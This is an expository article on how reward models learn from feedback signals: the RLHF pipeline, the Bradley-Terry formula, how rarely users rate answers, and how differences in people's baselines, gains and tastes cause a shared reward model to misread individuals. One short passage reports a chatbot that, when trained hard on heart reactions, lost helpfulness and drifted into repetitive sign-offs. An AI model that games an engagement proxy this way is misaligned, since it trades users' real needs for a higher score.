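# Individual Differences in Feedback Signals and the Limits of a Shared Reward Model

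## Feedback signals and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts a single score for how good an AI system's output is. It learns from feedback signals, which are anything a person does or shows that developers use as evidence of how good an output was for that person. Examples include pressing a thumbs-up button, scrolling quickly past an answer, and sweating more at the palms while reading. Developers use the scores to train or steer the AI system, and they usually fit one reward model to everybody's feedback and apply it to everybody. But people differ in both what they like and how they show it, so a shared reward model can repeatedly make the same error about a particular person.

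### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became famous with the release of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

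Suppose, to borrow an example from Lambert, a user tells a chatbot that she is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The language model produces two answers. One bluntly tells her to practice the slides, get some sleep, and stop overthinking it. The other opens with sympathy, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. Ruth, an annotator paid by the developers to judge answers, reads both and picks the sympathetic one. The interface may also ask her how strongly she prefers it, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly discard that rating and keep only which answer won. Ruth's choice shows that she found this answer better than the other one, not that it is correct.

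The reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it on many comparisons until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Then the chatbot generates several answers to each of many new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Ruth never sees these later answers, but if the reward model has learned from her and others to score sympathy above bluntness, the chatbot becomes more sympathetic toward everyone who uses it.

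RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly. In Lambert's account, RLHF mainly shapes style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to put into a rule. People are likely to differ on both.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To fit scores to choices, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them start from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

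P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and that A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of its score, then dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r(A)), gives the expression above.

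Suppose the reward model gives the sympathetic answer a score of 2.4 and the blunt one 1.4. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the sympathetic answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, and a score of 2.4 has no meaning by itself.

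Training penalizes the reward model more when it gave the annotator's choice a lower probability. For each comparison, the penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the sympathetic answer scores 1 point higher than the blunt one, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose the sympathetic answer and 1.31 when she chose the blunt one. Developers look for the scores that minimize the total penalty. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick the sympathetic answer, the best gap for that pair is about 1.

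### Kinds of feedback signal

Ruth's choice is explicit feedback because she gave it on purpose. Implicit feedback is what developers infer from a person's behavior or bodily signals while the person is doing something else.

| Kind | Signal | What developers or researchers take it to indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit judgment | Choice between two answers | The chosen answer is better for this person |
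| Explicit judgment | Rating, thumbs up or down, heart reaction | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction |
| Behavior | Clicking, copying or sharing | The answer was useful |
| Behavior | Repeating or rephrasing the question | The answer failed |
| Behavior | Dwell time (time spent on an answer), mouse and gaze position | Interest and attention |
| Physiology | Skin conductance | Arousal, pleasant or unpleasant |
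| Physiology | Heart rate | Arousal, effort or attention |
| Physiology | EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp) | Attention, or noticing an error |

Developers would rely on explicit judgments if people gave more of them, but annotation budgets run to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and ordinary users seldom rate responses. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 dislikes in about 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant (0.16%). *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations with an internal coding assistant at Google. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart.

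A higher estimate is that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes this figure from an earlier source and did not measure it. The measured rates don't quite refute it, because they count turns, messages and sessions rather than users, and someone who rates one answer in a hundred still counts as a user who gives feedback. In the Google data, the ratings fell in about 120 conversations, so up to a third of the 372 developers studied may have rated something. The measurements do show that nearly all individual answers go unrated.

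Users have little reason to rate responses because, as Hong and colleagues point out, a rating does almost nothing for the task in hand. The few ratings that arrive are also a skewed sample, since the people who give them often hold extreme opinions, according to *DRIFT*. Timing skews them further. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that users of Meta's social chatbots tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, and often skip it after a clarifying question. A model that predicts thumbs-ups therefore favors long answers over useful questions.

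Han and colleagues saw the effects of such a skew when they trained a chatbot using a reward model fitted to heart reactions, together with scores for helpfulness and safety. When they gave this reward model the heavier of the two weights they tried, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but the helpfulness score fell. Pushing the training too far produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

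Implicit signals are much more common. In the same 40,000 sessions that held 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues identified 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the sentiment of the developers' follow-up messages. It found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, over 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings, and its labels matched human readers' labels in 75% of the cases they checked. Most of that sentiment was negative, which seems to be true more widely. Positive feedback makes up only 1.25% of user messages in the data behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), since satisfied users often leave without comment.

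These signals are abundant but ambiguous. A user may share an answer because she admires it or because she wants to complain about it. Even whether a signal counts as positive or negative can depend on who interprets it. At Meta, Nie and colleagues treated a further message within ten minutes as a sign of an engaging answer. Hong and colleagues treat a further message as a sign of a bad answer if it comes too fast for the user to have read the previous reply. Both choices are defensible, because the first product is for companionship and entertainment and the second is largely for getting things done, but neither follows from the behavior alone.

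Missing feedback is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models feedback as Y = Y* × T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, and Y is 1 if the user copied the text. The log records only Y, so a missing copy may mean that the user disliked the answer or merely had no reason to copy it. People copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. The proposed method therefore estimates T separately, but only from the prompt and the answer, so it cannot reflect that T is near zero on every answer for someone who never copies anything.

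Bodily signals are even further removed from deliberate judgment. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, which happens in both delight and irritation. Heart rate also responds to posture and movement. These signals arrive continuously and require only that the person wear a sensor, but someone has to decide how to convert a reading, such as skin conductance in microsiemens, into a measure of satisfaction.

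### Calibration

Calibration means fitting the rule that converts a signal into a score. It is separate from making the instrument accurate. A webcam eye tracker, for example, needs adjusting to each user's face and screen. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, had participants make this adjustment during the recording of IFLLM, a dataset of mouse and gaze movements over chatbot answers. The adjustment establishes where a person is looking, but not whether a long look means pleasure or confusion.

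Hong and colleagues' rule for skimming flags an answer when the user's next message arrives within 30 seconds and also very soon relative to the answer's length. They based the thresholds on behavior just before explicit dislikes and use the same thresholds for all users. If a second person, Karl, reads unusually fast, he can finish a good answer and send his next question at once, and the rule will mark the answer as a failure. A language model then reviews the flagged cases and may catch some of these mistakes, but the published rule does not account for how fast a given user normally reads.

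Developers can calibrate at three levels:

- Pooled calibration fits one rule to everyone's data and applies it to everyone.
- Group calibration fits a separate rule for each set of people who share some trait, such as a language or an age band.
- Per-person calibration fits the rule to the individual, using that individual's own data.

Per-person calibration would solve Karl's problem by comparing his pace with his usual pace, provided the system had collected data on him for long enough to estimate it. Group calibration would help only if the groups happened to separate fast readers from slow ones. Pooled calibration is appealing largely because it needs no data from Karl.

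### Where the person drops out

The same choice arises in the reward model itself. Nie and colleagues list what their production reward model receives: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the description of the character the chatbot is playing, the conversation so far, and the answer to be scored. There is no entry for who the user is, or for which annotator made the comparison. Writing x for everything that precedes the answer, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

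P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

and this is a pooled reward model, one fitted to everyone's feedback without knowing who gave it. A personal version needs one more input:

P(A preferred to B by this user) = σ(r(x, A, user) − r(x, B, user))

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write the personal score as r_u(x, y), where y is the answer and u the user. In their example, one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, so a shared reward model scores the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. A shared model might still guess some preferences from the conversation history, such as that a user who writes terse messages would like a terse reply. But when two people type the same words, it must give an answer the same score for both.

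Suppose Karl would always choose the blunt answer to the panicking presenter, but 73% of annotators choose the sympathetic one. The pooled model predicts a 27% chance that Karl picks the blunt answer. As an estimate for the population, that 27% is uncertain by four or five percentage points with 100 comparisons and by less than half a point with 10,000, but the extra data doesn't make the prediction for Karl any less wrong.

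An annotator's accidental misclicks tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, because they go in both directions. Karl's case is instead a systematic misreading, meaning an error about a person that has a consistent direction and does not shrink with more of the same feedback. Many differences between people do not cause such errors, and a model that ignores them loses little. When does leaving the person out of the formula cause a systematic misreading?

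## Four ways people's feedback can differ, and which of them cause misreading

The answer depends on how the person differs from everyone else. A simple measurement model separates the possibilities:

signal = baseline + gain × value + noise

Value is how good an output is for a person. The baseline is the person's signal when the value is zero, and the gain is how far the signal moves, and in which direction, when the value rises by one. Noise is whatever changes from one reading to the next, such as a misclick or a distraction. Two people who read the same answer can give different signals because the answer is better for one of them, because their baselines or gains differ, or because of noise.

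Economists use almost the same equation for happiness surveys. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) describe a person's rating on a 0–100 slider as a "shifter", plus a "stretcher" times the average rating people would give in the same circumstances, plus error. The shifter corresponds to the baseline and the stretcher to the gain.

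### Three people and one threshold

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each read two chatbot answers while a sensor takes a reading in arbitrary units. Each likes one answer (value 1) and dislikes the other (value 0), and the readings contain no noise for now. Each pair of numbers in the table lists the reading for the liked answer first.

| Person | Baseline | Gain | Readings | Minus baseline | Scaled within person |
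|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Ben | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 and 6 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Cho | 4 | −1 | 3 and 4 | −1 and 0 | −1 and 1 |

A developer might decide that any reading above 5 means a satisfied user. Both of Ana's readings are below 5 and both of Ben's are above it, so under this rule everything she sees counts as bad and everything he sees counts as good.

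Subtracting each person's baseline fixes both cases, since any cut-off between 0 and 0.5 then sorts Ana's and Ben's answers correctly. But after the subtraction, Cho's liked answer has a reading of −1 and her disliked answer a reading of 0. A reward model fitted to her corrected readings would score the disliked answer higher, and a chatbot trained on those scores would give her more answers like it.

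Pooling the three people hides this. Their raw readings average 4.5 for liked answers and 4.0 for disliked ones, so a pooled model would learn that higher readings mean better answers. That is true for the group as a whole and for two of the people, but not for the third.

### What each correction removes

Averaging repeated readings reduces noise but leaves other differences, such as Ben's baseline of 6, unchanged. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so four readings halve it. Ben's signal moves a quarter as far as Ana's, so with equal noise it takes 16 times as many readings to see his preference as clearly as hers.

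A developer who knows a person's baseline can subtract it. With a sensor, the developer can measure the baseline while the person is at rest. Ratings have no resting level, so developers usually subtract the person's average rating instead. That average equals the baseline plus the gain times the average value of what the person rated, so subtracting it also removes any real difference in how well the system has served people. Benjamin and colleagues criticize standardizing survey answers within each person for the same reason.

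Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, avoid the problem by having several raters score the same material. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one of their models to news summaries that 15 trained raters had scored for OpenAI on seven-point scales. For a given summary, criterion and rater, the model sets

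log(P(score k) / P(score k−1)) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

A rater's severity is their baseline with the sign flipped, so harsher raters have lower baselines. Most raters had an estimated severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. These estimates require overlap between raters, because if two groups never score any of the same material, the model can't separate the effect of harsh raters from that of bad summaries.

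The corrections affected which AI models looked best. In the raw averages, a model trained on human-written summaries ranked above the best model trained with human feedback. A statistical model with no correction for raters already reversed that order, so correcting for severity did not cause the reversal. Adding the rater terms shifted the rankings further.

Differences in the size of the gain matter when a developer adds up people's signals. Suppose three people with Ben's gain prefer answer A, and Ana prefers answer B. After baseline subtraction, A gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points and B gets 2, so B wins even though three of the four people prefer A. Scaling within the person fixes this by subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, which measures how widely their readings spread. Ana and Ben then look identical, as the last column of the table shows.

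The evidence on whether such scaling helps in practice is mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated evaluation studies by sampling from about 140,000 expert ratings of machine translations. Scaling the scores made rankings of the translation systems more repeatable, though sometimes only slightly, and a more repeatable ranking may still be biased. But John Langford, program chair of the 2012 machine-learning conference ICML, reported that normalizing reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful." Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, cite his experience as a case where there was too little data to estimate each reviewer's scale.

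Too little data is an especially serious problem for gains, because dividing by a small, uncertain number magnifies every error in the reading. Benjamin and colleagues asked each person 18 questions designed to reveal how they use the scale. Even so, the typical error in one person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, while the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.38 across people. They advise against correcting individuals' ratings this way, and instead correct averages and correlations for the whole sample. That works for a happiness survey, but it helps less when a chatbot has to answer one person, such as Ben.

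Scaling also makes a person's score for one answer depend on what else they rated. If Ana's batch includes one dreadful answer, the spread of her readings grows, and scaling makes her other preferences look weaker. Knowles's *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, a study of an annual machine-translation competition, found a related weakness. In simulations based on real ratings, including an unusually good or bad system could change the final ranking.

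Pairwise comparison needs no estimates of baseline or gain. Ana's 4 ranks above her 2 and Ben's 6.5 above his 6, whatever their baselines. Comparison also works when the scales aren't linear. Wang and Shah allow each reviewer's scores to be any increasing function of the true value, so one reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 might correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9, but each reviewer's ranking is still correct.

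When choices are noisy, however, a larger gain makes them more consistent. If the noise has the form that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, Ana picks the answer she prefers σ(2) = 88% of the time, and Ben picks the one he prefers σ(0.5) = 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to Ben's choices would represent his inconsistency as a weak preference.

Comparison also requires the same person to see both answers. If Ana reads one and Ben the other, neither has ranked anything. Wang and Shah prove that scores on unknown scales are still useful in this case, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. Suppose that Ana and Ben both like answer A and dislike answer B, and that a coin flip decides who reads which. If Ana gets A, the scores are 4 for A and 6 for B, a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. If Ben gets A, they are 6.5 and 2, a gap of 4.5 in the right direction. The misleading gap is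 always the smaller of the two, so Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scoring answer more often when the gap is larger. One version picks it 83% of the time at a gap of 2 and 91% at a gap of 4.5, which makes it right about 54% of the time overall. This is only slightly better than guessing, but the rule beats guessing for any pair of increasing scales, and Wang and Shah show that no rule without randomness can guarantee that.

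This proof doesn't cover Cho because her scale decreases, and none of the four corrections helps her. Averaging makes her readings more precise but leaves them reversed. Scaling divides by a standard deviation, which is never negative, so it can't flip a sign. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's model gives each rater a severity but assumes that every rater is more likely to give high scores to better summaries. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), this tradition requires the data to fit the model rather than adjusting the model to fit the data, so an analyst would probably treat Cho as a faulty rater.

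When a person's gain is zero, the signal is just baseline plus noise. It has the same distribution for answers the person loves and answers the person hates, so no formula applied to it can distinguish the two. Dividing by a gain near zero only makes noise look like strong feelings. Some people's skin conductance barely responds to anything, and a user who never copies text has a gain of zero in the copying channel. For these people, the developer needs another channel, such as asking them.

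### When people want different things

Karl, who prefers the blunt reply for the panicking presenter, may have an ordinary baseline and gain. His signals represent him accurately. The error comes from fitting one score to everyone and applying it to him. None of the four corrections removes a difference in value, and none should, because value is what the developer wants to measure.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity or a momentary lapse. It proves that, under a fairly strict condition, a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks answers correctly by average value despite hidden context. The condition is that the differences between an answer's value to a particular person and its average value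 are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer (with a mild restriction on its shape), so that they behave like noise.

Real tastes often don't meet the condition. If Karl likes one blunt answer more than most people do, he probably likes the next one more too, so his differences are not independent. If one answer divides opinion and another mildly pleases everybody, the differences don't follow the same distribution either. Even when the condition holds, it only keeps the ranking by average value correct, and that ranking may still be wrong for Karl.

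Siththaranjan and colleagues show that without the condition, even unlimited comparisons can't in general reveal which answer has the higher average value. Pairwise comparison removes differences in gain by recording only which answer someone prefers, not how strongly. Three people who slightly prefer A and one who badly needs B produce the same votes as three who badly need A and one who slightly prefers B.

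### Systematic misreading, defined

JCGM, an international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement science, divides measurement error into two parts. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, while random error varies unpredictably.

The same split applies to feedback. A calibration rule uses a person's signals to estimate how much more that person values one answer than another. With ever more of the same feedback, the estimate would settle on a long-run figure. Random error is the gap between an actual estimate and that figure, and systematic error is the gap between that figure and the true difference in value. A systematic misreading is a systematic error that has a consistent direction for that person, such as the error in the pooled reward model's prediction for Karl.

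For Cho, the true difference between the liked and the disliked answer is 1, and the long-run estimate is −1. Suppose each of her readings also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pair of readings puts her two answers in the right order about 24% of the time. The average of 25 pairs does so about once in 5,000 tries, so more data makes the developer surer of the wrong conclusion. *Types of Measurement Error*, a US government guide to dietary surveys from the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, likewise warns that repeat measures of what people report eating do not reduce an error that always runs in one direction.

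Overall accuracy can't establish that a misreading is systematic. The threshold of 5 classifies half of Ana's answers and half of Ben's correctly, which is no better than random guessing. But random guessing would produce both kinds of error for each person, while the threshold's only errors are marking Ana's good answers bad and Ben's bad answers good.

A low average score doesn't establish one either, because the person may be getting bad answers. If nine out of ten answers disappoint Ana, her readings average 2.2. Subtracting her baseline correctly leaves 0.2, but subtracting her average would leave zero, the same as for a user who gets good answers.

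### Reversed gain or opposite tastes

The example stipulated which answers Cho likes, but a developer sees only her readings, which could have another explanation. Suppose Cho gave a reading of 3 to a long answer she liked and 4 to a short answer she disliked. Another user, Lena, likes short answers and dislikes long ones, with a baseline of 3 and a gain of +1. She gives the same readings to the same answers.

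This is no coincidence of the numbers. For any baseline b, gain g and value v,

b + g × v = (b + g) + (−g) × (1 − v)

The right-hand side describes a person with a new baseline, the opposite gain and the opposite tastes, and it gives the same signal for every answer. If the noise is alike too, no number of readings can distinguish Cho from Lena. A developer who assumes everyone's gain is positive will send both short answers. Lena will be happy with them, but Cho won't be, even though her readings will rise from 3 to 4 and the developer will count that as an improvement.

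Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. Someone who wants a thing and pursues it competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and reliably acts against their own wants. The proof assumes the observer already knows the person's behavior perfectly, so more observation can't tell the two apart.

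Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanation is at most slightly more complicated, so an observer can't rule it out on those grounds. A program that describes the competent person needs only two extra minus signs to describe the perverse one. The observer therefore has to bring in an assumption from outside the data, for instance that people mostly act in favor of what they want. That assumption is sensible for pressing a labeled button but much weaker for sweating.

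The developer can tell Cho from Lena by using anchors, which are items whose value to the person the developer already knows from another source. If there is no noise, two anchors are enough to determine a person's gain and baseline. If Cho's reading is 3 for an answer known to be good for her (value 1) and 4 for one known to be bad (value 0), her gain is (3 − 4) / (1 − 0) = −1 and her baseline is 4. The developer can then convert her other readings correctly.

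### Self-report as an anchor

If we ask Cho what an answer is worth to her, her rating is also a feedback signal, with its own baseline and gain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists continuing doubts about survey scales, including whether "6 out of 10" means the same thing for two people, or for one person a year apart. Survey researchers recognize several common response styles. Some people give high numbers to everything, some give low numbers, some favor the extremes, and some favor the midpoint.

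Benjamin and colleagues measured these differences using questions with the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a gray circle is. In their main sample of 3,358 online workers, a person whose shifter was one standard deviation above average gave ratings 7.87 points higher on the 100-point scale. They estimate that 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6, so a change in circumstances that moves one person's slider by 4 points can move another's by 16. Age, income, education and similar facts accounted for only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% in stretchers. When people answered again about seven weeks later, only half of the variance in shifters persisted, compared with nearly 90% for stretchers, which suggests that a baseline needs to be checked more often than a gain.

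Correcting for scale use seems to bring ratings closer to the facts. When people rated their own height from 0 to 100, the corrected ratings tracked their height in actual units better than the raw ones did. But everyone sees roughly the same gray circle, while two people may value a sympathetic answer quite differently. A developer who used such answers as common anchors would rule out in advance the differences in taste they wanted to find.

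Anchoring vignettes are meant to stay closer to the survey's subject. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people on the same scale they use for themselves, and researchers use those ratings to put the self-ratings on a common scale. In *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, for example, Swedish participants rated four imaginary people, ranging from one who was healthy to one with severe problems.

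The method assumes that everyone understands a vignette in the same way (vignette equivalence) and judges the character by the standards they apply to themselves (response consistency). *Slipping Anchor?* (2011) tested both assumptions on older English people's reports of their cognitive and physical functioning, and rejected both. It tested vignette equivalence by looking for systematic variation in how far apart people perceived two vignettes to be, and response consistency by using objective measures of functioning. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found both assumptions violated in comparisons between eight countries in Africa and Asia, although vignette equivalence held within some of them. A change that helps meet one assumption can undermine the other. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* points out that more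 detail helps respondents picture the same patient, but also makes the patient less like them and harder to empathize with.

These failures are damaging if the goal is to put everyone's satisfaction on one scale, but detecting a reversed gain requires much less. The developer can show Cho two answers, ask which she prefers, and check whether her bodily signal was higher or lower for the one she picks. Her habits with rating scales don't affect a choice between two options, and *Anchoring vignette*, which used samples from China and the United States, found that forced-choice questions dealt with response bias better than vignettes did. The test still assumes that Cho, asked directly, will usually name the answer she prefers.

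For explicit feedback, it looks safe to assume that nearly everyone's gain has the same sign. In the distribution that Benjamin and colleagues fitted, a negative stretcher has a probability below 0.03%, though a fitted bell curve is weak evidence about rare exceptions. Their slider was labeled "Lowest level possible" at one end and "Highest level possible" at the other. Heart rate and skin conductance have no such labels, so there is much less reason to expect their gain to have the same sign for everyone.

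## When the same bodily reaction means different things in different people

Two standard measures in psychophysiology, the study of how the body responds to mental events, show why developers can't take the sign of a bodily signal for granted. Skin conductance is how easily a weak electric current passes through the skin, and it rises with sweating. The startle blink is the reflex twitch of the muscle around the eye after a sudden loud noise. Researchers record the twitch with electrodes below the eye.

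Skin conductance and the startle blink both follow predictable patterns when averaged over many people and pictures. *Intraindividual Variability Matters* (Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that found larger skin conductance responses to exciting pictures, whether pleasant or unpleasant, than to neutral ones. That work also found that the startle blink is stronger while a person looks at something unpleasant and weaker while they look at something pleasant. Psychologists therefore use skin conductance to measure arousal (how activated a person feels) and startle to measure valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is).

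To tell whether a user liked an answer, a developer needs to know whether the reaction was pleasant or unpleasant (its valence). Skin conductance alone can't separate the two, because it rises with both kinds of excitement, so the same rise can mean that the user liked one answer and disliked the next. Startle would be more useful, but eliciting it in these experiments required bursts of noise at around 100 decibels, which few chatbot users would tolerate.

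### Fingerprints and populations

Researchers disagree about how consistently feelings match bodily reactions. On the fingerprint view, each emotion has a typical bodily pattern. Fear, for example, might come with a faster heartbeat, sweatier skin and a drop in skin temperature. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) explain that the pattern needn't appear in full every time, just as a real fingerprint may be smudged. But it should appear in many instances of fear, across people and situations, and no more often than chance in other emotions.

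On the populations view, fear is a collection of episodes that normally differ from one another. The name comes from Darwin's idea that a species is a population of differing individuals, not imperfect copies of an ideal specimen. In each episode of fear, the body does what the situation requires. Someone about to run needs the heart to pump more blood, while someone who freezes and watches does not, though both may say they are afraid.

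The averages for skin conductance and startle are the best evidence for regularity. Several research groups have also trained classifiers that use bodily or brain recordings to distinguish anger, fear and sadness more accurately than chance. But Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* that the pattern for a given emotion differs from study to study, even when the studies use the same methods, stimuli and population. A classifier can do well within one experiment by learning whatever happened to separate the emotions there.

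The best-known evidence for variation is a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues of experiments on the autonomic nervous system, which controls automatic functions such as heart rate and sweating. Hoemann and colleagues report that this and two earlier meta-analyses found that responses varied considerably within each emotion and overlapped considerably between emotions. They add that a meta-analysis can't settle the matter because it combines results across people and situations, so it can't measure how much one person varies.

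Hoemann and colleagues had volunteers wear heart monitors and motion sensors for eight hours a day on about 14 days. Whenever the time between heartbeats changed sharply while a volunteer was sitting or standing still, a phone app prompted them to report how they felt. For each of the 46 people analyzed, an algorithm sorted these episodes by six measures of heart function, without using their answers, and found between three and eight recurring patterns.

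The patterns didn't match the emotions. On average, a given emotion word appeared in two of a person's patterns, and one participant used "tired", "calm" and "bored" in all four of theirs. Some broad patterns recurred across people, but they didn't correspond to particular feelings.

A defender of fingerprints could reasonably reply that ordinary days contain little intense fear or anger, and that all six measures concern the heart, so they would have missed a pattern in sweating or skin temperature. But neither reply helps a developer much, since reading a chatbot's answers is also an ordinary, mostly mild activity.

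### What averaging hides

Koppold and colleagues extended the two views from named emotions to valence and arousal, and tested them against each other by reanalyzing data from two samples. The larger sample had 695 people according to the abstract, but the skin conductance analysis covers 483 and the startle analysis about 400. Participants in the larger sample looked at 36 pictures twice each, and afterwards rated how pleasant and arousing each one was. The smaller sample of 64 students looked at pictures, listened to sounds and imagined scenes.

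The analysis first sorts each person's trials by that person's own ratings, for example from calmest to most exciting. It then measures how similar the bodily responses were for every pair of trials, which gives a grid of similarities. Koppold and colleagues compared this grid with two predictions:

- The nearest-neighbor model predicts that trials with similar ratings produce similar responses anywhere on the scale, as the fingerprint view implies.
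- The "Anna Karenina" model predicts that trials at one end of the scale all produce similar responses, while trials at the other end differ from one another, roughly as the populations view implies. For skin conductance, the calm trials should be alike and the exciting ones different. For startle, the pleasant trials should be alike and the unpleasant ones different.

The outcome depended on whether they averaged everyone's responses first and then built one grid, or built a grid for each person and then averaged the grids. The table gives the correlation between each averaged grid and each prediction in the larger sample, after removing the overlap between the two predictions.

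| Signal and rating | Order of steps | Nearest neighbor | Anna Karenina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance, arousal | Average people, then compare trials | 0.58 | −0.18 |
| Skin conductance, arousal | Compare trials within each person, then average | −0.02 | 0.57 |
| Startle, valence | Average people, then compare trials | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Startle, valence | Compare trials within each person, then average | 0.00 | 0.63 |

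So the same recordings support either view. To decide between them, Koppold and colleagues compared each averaged grid with the grids of individual participants. For skin conductance, the grid made by averaging across people first had a mean correlation of 0.001 with individuals' grids, against 0.054 for the grid made by comparing within people first. For startle, the figures were 0.007 and 0.068. The second method's advantage is statistically clear, but even its correlations are tiny, and neither average tells us much about any one participant.

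In the smaller sample, the skin conductance result was replicated for pictures, sounds and imagined scenes, but the startle result mostly was not. Within-person comparison again gave the more representative grid, although the link with valence reappeared only partly for sounds and not for pictures or imagined scenes. Koppold and colleagues suggest that the longer session and quieter noise bursts may have obscured the link.

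Koppold and colleagues conclude that similar feelings can go with different bodily responses, particularly when the feelings are exciting or unpleasant. The data fit that conclusion, but inconsistent reactions within each person could produce the same pattern. Suppose Ana's palms barely react to calm pictures and react to exciting ones only on some trials, because her attention wanders or she gets used to the experiment. Her responses will then be more alike on calm trials than on exciting ones, as the Anna Karenina model predicts. Averaging over hundreds of people would hide these lapses, and the average response would still rise steadily with excitement. Koppold and colleagues mention that the calm responses may be alike only because they are near the minimum. They also note that participants rated the pictures after the recording, so a rating may not match the feeling at the time.

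If Ana's variation is noise, calibration will recover her gain by averaging more of her readings. If it depends on the situation, she has no single gain to recover, and a rule fitted to her in one setting may fail in another. This analysis can't show how Ana differs from Ben, because it compares each person's trials only with that person's other trials.

### People whose skin barely responds

Research on fear conditioning shows the clearest differences between people. In a typical experiment, participants repeatedly see two pictures. An electric shock follows one (the danger cue) but never the other (the safe cue). Most researchers use skin conductance to judge whether participants have learned the difference, and they often exclude people whose skin doesn't respond.

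Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues (2019) examined this practice in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions*. One of their examples was a dataset of 119 people. Each person saw two pictures, a danger cue and a safe cue, 14 times each and received 14 shocks. A response had to reach 0.01 microsiemens to count. Participants failed to respond to 10% of the shocks and 48% of the cues (38% for danger, 59% for safe).

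These percentages are shares of presentations, so the lack of a response to half of the cues doesn't mean that half of the participants were non-responders. Lonsdorf and colleagues reserved that term for people who had no response to 10 or more of the 14 shocks. Three of the 119 participants (2.5%) met this criterion, and they didn't respond to the cues either. In a second dataset, with a threshold of 0.02 microsiemens and a cut-off of six out of nine shocks without a response, 19 of about 326 people with usable recordings (roughly 6%) were non-responders.

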